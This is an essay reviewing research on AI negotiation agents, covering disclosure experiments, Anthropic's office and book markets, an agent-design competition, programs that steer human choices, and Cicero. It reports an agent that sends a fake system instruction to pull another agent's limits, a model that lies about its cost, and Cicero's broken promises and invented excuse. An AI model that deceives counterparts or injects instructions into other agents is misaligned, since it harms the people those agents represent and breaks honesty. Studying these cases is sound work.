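Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 made these three exchanges in one market, the first with the least disclosure, the second with coarse disclosure and the third with full disclosure. From the exact values, A could see that B would still gain from a worse exchange.

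Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the counterpart's gain and the total, compared with the previous offer. If B proposes two X for two Y and A replies with one X for two Y, A gains 20 more, B gains 80 less and the total falls by 60. The measure leaves out extraction that doesn't shrink the total, such as through a new price for the machine, where the total would stay at 40.

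Exact values hurt some models and helped others. The figures are shares of the greatest possible total gain, averaged over 90 markets.

| Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while the older Grok 4.3 did better. In the table, the models that did worse had already found nearly all the gains from a ranking, so they had little left to find, whereas the models that improved had been missing good trades.

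In markets where the second agent had more room to extract, moving from coarse to full disclosure raised extractive counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Opus 5.5. With GPT-6 Sol, full disclosure in these markets raised the second agent's gain by 11.1% of the possible total and cut the first agent's by 22.5%. But GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers under full disclosure and still reached higher totals. With Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both agents gained from full disclosure in every type of market.

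Exact values helped more when there were more goods to trade. With two goods, the best exchange is usually to swap everything each side has too much of, and a ranking is enough to find it. Erdogan and colleagues also ran markets with ten goods, where that swap reaches only 43% to 72% of the possible gains because some transfers give a good to the agent that values it less. Agents can't identify those transfers from a ranking alone. In these markets, exact values led to better proposals from all ten models and higher total gains for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's gains stayed about the same. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

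### The last offer

Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome of a single-item sale by the product of the two sides' gains, as in Nash's solution. They scaled the scores so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. For the machine, a price of 80 scores 1, a price of 90 scores 0.75 and a price of 99 scores about 0.10.

Full disclosure often produced more deals on more lopsided terms. With a limit of six messages, Grok 4.7 reached agreement in 80% of negotiations under coarse disclosure and in all of them under full disclosure, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. With a limit of four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% and lowered the average score of its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24. When failed negotiations count as 0, full disclosure raised the score at the six-message limit for seven of the ten models, including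 GPT-6 Sol, which went from 0.71 to 0.83.

The rules gave a large advantage to whoever spoke first. Talks were limited to two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject, so the first speaker could make the last offer. There was no penalty for delay. A first speaker who knows both sides' limits and expects a purely self-interested reply should therefore hold out for nearly the whole surplus, whatever the message limit.

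| Model | Messages | Disclosure | Seller's share if seller starts | Seller's share if buyer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Full | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | Full | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Full | 98.7% | 17.4% |

A negotiation limited to two messages is the ultimatum game, and GPT-5.1 played it as theory predicts in both roles. It also used the deadline in longer negotiations. Under full disclosure, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a final offer on the fifth message, and in 13 of those the proposer asked for more than it had before. Under coarse disclosure, five reached a final offer on the fifth message, and the proposer raised its demand in two of them.

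Claude Opus 5.5 moved towards an even split as the talks got longer. Under full disclosure, the average score of its agreements was 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. It divided the surplus very differently from Grok 4.7, and better information about the counterpart cannot explain the difference, because both models had the same information, the same instructions and the same chance to make the last offer.

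When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact figures to the seller alone, the result depended on who sent the first message. In two-message negotiations that the seller started, the seller gained more than under coarse disclosure for all ten models. When the buyer started, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten, because the seller could only accept or reject the buyer's offer and so had little use for knowing the buyer's limit.

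In a simpler kind of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would lose it money. This happened in 13 of the 180 negotiations under least and coarse disclosure, and in none under full disclosure. In 11 of the 13, it had written in its reasoning that it should reject the offer.

An agent can also mislead its counterpart about its limit. In one negotiation, the seller, Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. Neither knew the other's limit. Sonnet falsely told the buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. GPT-5.1 concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and stopped at 26. Sonnet rejected that offer too, although accepting it would have gained Sonnet 3.6.

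### When everyone names a price at once

The largest losses came in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others'. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, and the auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

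| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse | Share of possible gains, full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the total for nine of the ten models, all but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every worthwhile pair it formed had traded, every model's total would have exceeded 99% of the maximum. But sellers set their asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine.

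The machine example shows why. A seller who knows only her own cost of 60 doesn't know how much the buyer would pay, and might ask for 65. If she knows that the buyer would pay 100, she might ask for 90. The buyer, who can see her cost, might bid 70. The machine then goes unsold, and a surplus of 40 is lost. This is the Nash demand game with both players asking for too much, and the auction gave the agents no second round in which to back down. The damage was greatest in markets where every worthwhile trade had a wide margin, because a wide margin gives both sides more surplus to try to capture.

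Exact figures did help when only one side had them. In a smaller test with four models, disclosing the figures only to sellers raised their share of the gains, and disclosing them only to buyers lowered it. All the agents knew which side had the figures.

### Tone, probabilities and facts

In each of these games the counterpart was also a language model, so a bad result could come from either side. For their test, TERMS-Bench, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, replaced the counterpart with a program whose rules they knew completely. The program's reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. It decides on a price, and a language model then puts the decision into words. Each of 13 models haggled with it over a single price in 1,800 negotiations.

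The program's wording gave reliable clues to its stance in some versions and almost none in paired versions. The wording never changed the program's prices, so by Blackwell's result an ideal negotiator would do at least as well on average with the clues as without them. All 13 models did worse with the clues, by between 0.9% of the available surplus for GPT-5.4 and 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The drop was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle. The effect was weaker for all 11 models that the researchers retested with real products and price histories from Amazon.

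Models with more accurate beliefs about the other side did not tend to get better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the program's hidden traits but came ninth of 13 in surplus. Opus 4.6 came first, with 69% of the available surplus. The leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds of talks, and some became less accurate.

The researchers then gave the agents better beliefs. In one version, each agent received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the hidden traits after every message. In another, it learned the traits themselves. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual result and that of a calculated reference strategy each step closed.

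| Model | Exact probabilities | Then the true traits | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Opus 4.7 beat the reference strategy when it was told the counterpart's actual limit, whereas perfect probabilities had barely helped it. GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, could not use either kind of information. The strong models could therefore take more from a counterpart when they knew its limit for certain, but were poor at acting on a well-founded guess.

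### A seller who has to find out

An agent can also make an offer in order to learn about its counterpart from the reply. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this in a supply-chain negotiation whose equilibrium they could calculate. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to each side by a fraction both know.

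In equilibrium, a seller who goes first screens buyers, offering a contract that a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will refuse. The seller learns from the reply which buyer it faces, and a low-demand buyer's counteroffer settles the deal in the second round. The language models did not screen. When they opened as sellers, they proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the quantities that suit the two kinds of buyer.

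Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, where each model played against itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, ignoring delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After accounting for delay, they captured 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

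The models adjusted to the other side's patience in the right direction, but by too little. When each round reduced a deal's value by 60% for the buyer and only 10% for the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but the AI buyers got 40.2%. When the figures were reversed, the equilibrium share was about 91%, but they got 70.9%. The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%.

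Buyers showed some strategic sense. In their written reasoning, they planned to pass for a low-demand buyer at an average rate of 13.8% when their demand was high, compared with 1.3% when it was low. But they made such plans least often when they were impatient, which is when they have the most reason to in equilibrium.

### Why the results differ

The car sellers gained nothing from knowing their buyers' priorities, but GPT-6 Sol's agents extracted more when they knew each other's values. The form of the information probably explains much of this difference. A seller who knows that the buyer's limit is 100 can find her best price by subtraction, whereas one who knows only that the buyer considers delivery critical has to decide what to ask for in exchange and then protect that exchange over many turns. Cosentino and colleagues supplied the second kind of information. In the trading game,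 Erdogan and colleagues saw the increase in extraction when they replaced rankings with exact values, and the strongest models tested by Zhang and colleagues improved most when they learned the hidden facts.

The instructions also differed. The car agents were supposed to maximise their own utility, but their prompts also included "Making a deal is important!" and, from the sixteenth turn, an instruction to converge. That would encourage the concessions that the researchers saw agents make without getting anything in return. Erdogan and colleagues told their bargaining agents that agreement, equality and fairness carried no extra reward, and gave their trading agents a step-by-step procedure for calculating the counterpart's gain from each serious proposal. Some of the extraction may therefore come from the prompts.

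The effect of model generation is harder to isolate. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are 2025 models, and most of Erdogan and colleagues' ten are newer, so some of the difference may be due to progress. But GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna belong to the same generation and responded to exact values in opposite ways, so release date does not reliably predict a model's response. Experiments that pair identical models also cannot show whether a more capable agent takes more from a weaker one.

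Pairing a model with itself also makes it hard to tell which side is responsible for a lopsided deal. In Liang and Xu's data, buyers using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91.4% of the surplus from sellers using the same model. Qwen3-Max could be a tough buyer or a soft seller. When Liang and Xu paired it with the leading OpenAI and Google models, it kept only 27.3% of the surplus as a seller, so soft selling was a large part of the imbalance. Erdogan and colleagues also ran six pairings of different models. Full disclosure lowered the total in the auctions for all six, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, so the auction result does not depend on identical agents making identical mistakes.

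All of these negotiations were between AI programs, with no real money at stake. The buyers that lost most could not resent an unfair price or call another supplier. The researchers also supplied only true information about the other side, whereas in practice a model of the other party is an estimate and can be wrong.

Roth and Murnighan varied whether both sides knew who knew what in bargaining between people, but none of the four studies did this with AI agents. An agent that knew its limit had leaked might bargain quite differently, perhaps by making a commitment before the other side could use the information. The four studies also set every negotiating agent to pursue its own side's gain. Garcia Segura and colleagues isolated the effect of an agent's goal in the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing only the shaper's rewards. None of the four ran the equivalent test in negotiation, which would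 give two agents the same exact knowledge of a buyer's limit and ask one for the highest price and the other for an even split.

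## Do stronger AI agents take more from weaker ones?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco. Some employees had a weaker agent than others and did not know it. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and it posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the person it represented.

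Four copies of this market ran at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus copies was real. After filling in a survey about all four copies, people exchanged goods and money according to its deals. The agents in that copy made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

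### What the better agent was worth

People in the mixed markets were randomly assigned a model, so differences between the people or their goods are unlikely to explain the gaps.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Estimated difference | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 5.7% |
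| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 1.1% |
| Price when the seller's agent is Opus, all four markets | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price when the buyer's agent is Opus, all four markets | −$2.45 | 1.5% |

The $3.64 figure is based on only 44 items. The two figures below it use all 782 deals in the four markets and control for the model on the other side of each deal. Together they imply that the same item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so the stronger agent's owner gained a lot relative to the price.

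A higher price only divides the surplus differently, but the extra deals might have added to it. People in the real market averaged about 5.4 deals each, counting purchases and sales, so two more is a large difference. But an item can be sold only once, so an Opus agent may have won a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The three markets that were not real averaged about 199 deals, more than the real one, and two of the three were mixed, so there is no sign that weaker agents reduced the total number of deals.

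The most direct comparison of unequal agents is also the least reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model when it compares the same items, so much of the gap may come from Haiku buying different items.

Anthropic also notes that the deals were not randomly assigned. If Opus was better at finding promising trading partners, the price estimates would overstate how well it bargained with the partners it had. The participants were volunteers from one company who would meet their trading partners in person, and the researchers did not try to make the market especially competitive.

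### Asking for a tougher agent

Some participants asked for a friendly agent that would not embarrass them in front of colleagues, while others wanted one that would make very low first offers. The researchers had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had done so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but neither difference was statistically significant.

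This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions. Nobody knows how the friendly sellers would have done with an aggressive agent. The result also seems to conflict with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects results.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, had employees in six offices each bring a book to give away and tell Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor, and the aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

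Yale researchers have compared more models, simulating negotiations among five leading ones to find out which comes out ahead and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). In its December 2026 announcement, Yale did not name the models or the winner, or indicate how large the gaps are.

### Agents that barely know their own side

The book market also tested how well each agent knew its principal, the person it acted for. Participants ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

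Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but it still allows many bad swaps. Two agents might exchange books because each thinks its principal would prefer the other's. If each is right 61% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both people gain in about 37% of swaps, only one gains in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Real agents probably do better, because the strongest preferences should be the easiest to get right.

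The researchers concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. A more accurate model of the other party would not have fixed this. An agent that gives away the book its owner would have liked best has failed to discover what its owner values, and the other side may gain nothing from the loss.

In a similar case from the first market, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste accurately but had not learned from a ten-minute interview that he already had that snowboard.

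### Friendly agents and ruthless ones

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) held model strength constant. In a competition, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. Every agent negotiated with every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer covered several issues, which left room for value discovery. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

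| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a deal | More often | No clear difference |
| Own gain over all talks on several issues | Higher | No clear difference |
| Own gain when they reached a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Total gain when they reached a deal on several issues | No clear difference | Lower |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No clear difference |

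Warm agents did well mainly by avoiding failed talks. Suppose a warm seller of the machine closes eight sales in ten at a price of 80, and a ruthless one closes four in ten at 95. The ruthless seller gains 35 from each sale and the warm one 20, but the warm seller averages 16 per negotiation, compared with 14 for the ruthless one.

These are correlations, since the researchers did not randomly assign warmth to agents. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

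A larger version of the study, with over 180,000 negotiations, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in June 2026. In the earlier version, warm agents got worse terms in the deals they made, so GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release from MIT, oversimplifies when it says that warm agents consistently beat cold ones. The release also describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it that only winning mattered. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to win much.

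A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to put building rapport above everything else and to use whatever it learned by listening "to get every drop of value you can". It reached deals, created value, took a good share of it and left its counterparts satisfied. By Klenk's standard this is manipulation, because the agent listens only to take more, and the counterpart's satisfaction is no evidence against that.

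The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", got its counterparts to reveal their limits. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening position to its best and final one, and promising to keep the answers hidden. Whenever the counterpart then proposed terms worse than those it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that, a question borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

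Inject+Voss's result is the competition's clearest case of an agent using knowledge about its counterpart to get a larger share, and the agents ran on the same model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini could hardly use a counterpart's true limit even when the researchers supplied it. Inject+Voss's instructions explained what to do with the limit, which may have made the difference. But it ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall score.

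The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote a plan before each negotiation that covered its own aims, how much each issue mattered, its price limits, the counterpart's likely priorities and possible strategies. It had safeguards to keep this plan from its counterparts. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. Estimating the counterpart's priorities was only one part of its preparation, so we cannot tell how much of its success that estimate explains.

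### Where the advantage comes from

Opus might have got better prices because it started from better asking prices, understood its counterparts better, or was generally more competent. Two sales from the office market give some clues.

One employee was selling a lab-grown ruby. In one market, an Opus agent asked $60 for it, several buyers bid against each other, and it sold for $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. The final prices differed by $30, but the opening prices already differed by $20. If Opus named its price before anyone replied, it could not have based that price on a model of a particular buyer, though it may have had a better idea than Haiku of what buyers in general would pay.

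In an all-Opus market, one employee's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent asked about $75 for a folding bike that needed some repairs. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on the seller's counteroffer of $65. A seller best-responding to the buyer's stated budget would have asked for well over $75 and would not have dropped $10 at the first counteroffer. When a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got $38. The Opus agent did much better than Haiku while making little apparent use of what it knew about its counterpart, much like the car sellers that Cosentino and colleagues studied.

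General competence could include following up more offers, noticing that several people want the same item, or avoiding mistakes like Claude Sonnet 5's attempts to accept prices that would lose it money. A stronger model may also learn more about its principal's limits from the same interview. The two extra deals per person fit this explanation well, but nobody has measured how much of the price gap it accounts for.

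An experiment could separate these explanations by testing all four combinations of Opus and Haiku as the model that sets the opening price and the model that haggles. Suppose an all-Opus seller gets $2.68 more than an all-Haiku one, and Haiku gets $1.80 more when Opus sets its opening price. Then about two-thirds of the advantage comes from the opening price.

Half of the agents in each combination would also learn the counterpart's exact limit. If Haiku catches up with Opus when both know the limit, Opus was ahead because it estimated the limit better. If Opus stays ahead, it is better at using the information or at some other part of bargaining. Every agent would get an exact list of its own principal's values, so differences in how well agents read the interview could not affect the result. The counterpart would be a program with fixed rules, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, so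 a seller could not look strong just because its buyer conceded easily.

Two further checks would show whether an agent is modelling its counterpart. Researchers could have it write down its estimate of the buyer's limit before each offer, then compare that estimate with the actual limit. They could also check whether it asks different buyers for different prices, since an agent that just opens high will ask everyone for the same amount.

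Splitting even the office market's 782 deals across the design's eight versions would leave fewer than 100 for each, which is probably too few to detect differences of a dollar or two. Re-running the same market many times, as the researchers did with the books, would solve this.

### A loss that nobody noticed

People with Haiku agents got worse deals but showed little sign of noticing in the survey. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, an average near 4 could hide unfairness, because Haiku's losses as a buyer and as a seller would cancel out. But participants also rated their satisfaction with each deal, and people with Opus agents averaged only 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference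 that could easily be chance.

The researchers also asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets, and 52 of the 69 finished this survey. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Some participants may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to pick up. People may also have ranked a market higher because they liked what they got there, even if they had paid too much.

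Still, they had more to go on than ordinary customers would, because they saw all four results side by side. Someone who sells a bike for $38 in a normal market never finds out that another agent would have got $65. By a rough estimate from the price figures, Haiku cost someone with five or six deals around $14.

The risk that the other side will object does much to restrain a negotiator. Students facing an extortionate program cooperated less, even though this lowered their own payoffs, and other agents walked away from "The Art of the Deal". Both groups could see that something was wrong. If bad terms look normal, the owner of a weaker agent has no reason to refuse them, ask for better ones or switch to another model, so the stronger side loses nothing by taking more.

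One could reply that these were real agreements. Nobody threatened or deceived the bike's owner, and if $38 was above her minimum, selling left her better off than keeping the bike. People who hire an inexpensive lawyer also get worse results without anyone exploiting them. This is a good reply to the charge that the buyer did something wrong, and the buyer's agent may have only made a reasonable offer.

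But someone who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows it. These participants did not know which model they had, and the agents closed the deals without asking them. They had agreed to use an agent, but that is little evidence that they would have accepted the price. Nash also assumed equal bargaining skill when he derived the even split. When one person's agent is more capable, the price partly reflects that difference in skill, even if neither agent has tried to model the other.

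## Can AI systems profit from a model of human behaviour?

In Anthropic's office market, people let an agent bargain for them. Someone who deals with an AI system directly may instead face a program that its owner trained on the choices of many earlier people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave the clearest early demonstration that such training works.

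The researchers first recorded people doing a task in its ordinary form, and trained a small recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a running memory of earlier events, to predict each person's next choice. They then kept this imitation unchanged and trained a second program against it by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the imitation behaved as they wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on real people. Finally, they tested the second program on new participants recruited online. In two of the three tasks, the imitation also followed each participant's choices as they happened, so the second program could respond to them. The imitations had at most ten memory cells.

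### Steering choices and causing errors

In the first task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times, and each choice earned them either a cent or nothing. Before each choice, the program decided whether each square would pay. It had to give each square exactly 25 rewards, and its goal was to get people to choose one of the squares, the target.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on data from 484 people and tested the program on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

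The program did this by timing the rewards. It began with a run of rewards on the target. Once a person settled on that square, the program used up the other square's rewards while they weren't choosing it, and rewarded the target only now and then. If they switched, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back, so the program put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

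The 70% measures influence, not whether anyone lost money. Someone who always chose the target would have earned 25 cents, the same as someone who never chose it.

The program needed an accurate model of how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. With the imitation of people, that version did so only 58.1% of the time. The version trained against the imitation got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2% of the time.

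The second task tested self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The program controlled only the order of the shapes. The researchers trained the imitation on data from 770 people and tested the program on 139. Participants made an average of 11.7 errors when the program chose the order and 9.5 when the order was random.

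People make more of these errors as the task goes on, so the program put more of the rare shapes near the end. It could not put them all there, because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. This program received no information about a participant's responses, so it caused the extra errors using only a general model of people.

### One model and two goals

The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor gets 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and earned a cent per unit. The program played the trustee and could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

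Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on 232 people whose trustee made random repayments. These people usually sent more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two trustees against the imitation. One got a reward equal to its own earnings, while the other got a reward only at the end of the game, which was higher the closer the two players' total earnings were.

In a single round, if an investor sends x and the trustee receives 3x, the trustee can make their earnings equal by returning 2x − 10, which leaves each with 10 + x. This is possible only if the investor sends at least 5.

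| Investor sends | Trustee receives | Repayment that equalises | Each ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The trustee trained to maximise its own earnings played 209 people and earned significantly more than the random trustee or the equalising one. It began with high repayments, returning up to 75% to people who had sent little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The equalising trustee played 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the other two. It also repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to send enough for it to equalise the totals later.

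Both trustees relied on the same predictions about people, so their different goals explain why one took more and the other shared. Garcia Segura and colleagues got a similar result with language models by changing only the shaper's rewards, but these trustees played with humans.

The second trustee aimed for equality rather than the best deal for both sides, so ending every round with 15 each would have met its goal as well as ending with 30 each. Both trustees also chose their repayments for the effect on the investor, so the program steered people even when its goal was fair.

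The two trustees did slightly worse against people than against the imitation. So did the program in the first task, which got the imitation to choose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose data they used for training. They also warn that a program trained this way can push people into situations that never came up in the original data, where the imitation's predictions may be poor.

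### Predicting people in order to propose plans

Meta's Cicero (2022) used predictions of what people would do to negotiate with them. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once, and their agreements aren't binding.

Cicero began with a model, trained on records of human games, of how people move in a given position after a given conversation. It then assumed that people lean towards moves that benefit them:

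chance of a move ∝ (how often people make it) × exp(its value to them / λ)

Suppose people in a neighbour's position keep a truce 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 1 more to them than keeping the truce. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.72, or about 0.54, so the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40%. A very large λ would leave the chance near 20%, which is close to Kadane and Larkey's advice to rely on the record. A λ near zero would make an attack almost certain, as it would be for Harsanyi's rational player.

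Cicero chose moves that did well against these predictions. Before writing to another player, it planned moves for both of them that would benefit Cicero and that the other player would probably accept. A language model turned this plan into a message. Meta reported that over 40 online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

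Meta called Cicero largely honest, on the grounds that its messages reflected the moves it planned when it sent them. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023). In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England there. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When a player asked why it had been away, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

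The disagreement is partly about what a promise is. Cicero made a new plan after each message, so it could sincerely propose an alliance and attack a few minutes later. Meta's standard requires a message to match Cicero's plan when it wrote the message, while Park and colleagues also expect Cicero to keep its word. The promise to England is harder to defend even by Meta's standard, since Cicero had already discussed the attack with Germany.

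However, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concludes that Cicero won mainly through strategy, was relatively cooperative, and was not very good at persuasion or deception. Researchers ran 24 games between Cicero and 69 people, with two to four people in each game, and Cicero won 20. They recorded players' intended moves before any messages were sent, to see whether talking to Cicero changed them. People could often tell which player was Cicero, especially if they had played against it before.

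### Bargaining with language models

Recent language models can negotiate about as well as trained negotiators. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students at the end of a negotiation course bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5 for up to six rounds.

In the first exercise, the students were selling a property and negotiated only the price. They averaged 39.7% of the surplus over 89 sessions, which left about 60% for GPT-5. In the second, students negotiated several terms of a job, just after extra training in trading one issue for another. They averaged 53.8% over 55 sessions. The agent in this exercise had an add-on that tracked the talks, inferred what the counterpart wanted and planned each round.

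The students' preparation also changed between the two exercises, so the results do not show that people are worse than GPT-5 at haggling and better at complex deals. In the first exercise the students always played the seller, and that role may explain part of the gap.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the possible total surplus two negotiators of the same kind reached in a similar job negotiation. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%, and two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%. With the add-on, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 80% to 90.3%, while GPT-5 gained only one point. Estimating the other side's preferences and planning better therefore seem to help weaker models find value that GPT-5 mostly finds anyway.

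*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and programs that use Bayes' rule in the same trading game. The Bayesian programs pursued their own surplus aggressively, and many offers in their games were rejected. The language models accepted most offers, and people made concessions to be fair. Total gains could be similar even when players bargained very differently, so similar totals are weak evidence that two negotiators treat their counterparts alike.

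People also bargain differently when they think the other side is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each counterpart as human or AI, but every player was human.

| In groups with both labels | "Human" players | "AI" players |
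|---|---|---|
| Average first offer from a "human" player facing one of each | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| Share of rounds in which they were part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Average payoff over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.725 |

The AI label cost players about 18% of their earnings. The loss was similar whether the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.148 a round) or as independent (£0.160). Someone who sends an agent to bargain with a human might therefore start at a disadvantage, even if the agent bargains well. Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether players expected AI to accept less or thought it deserved less.

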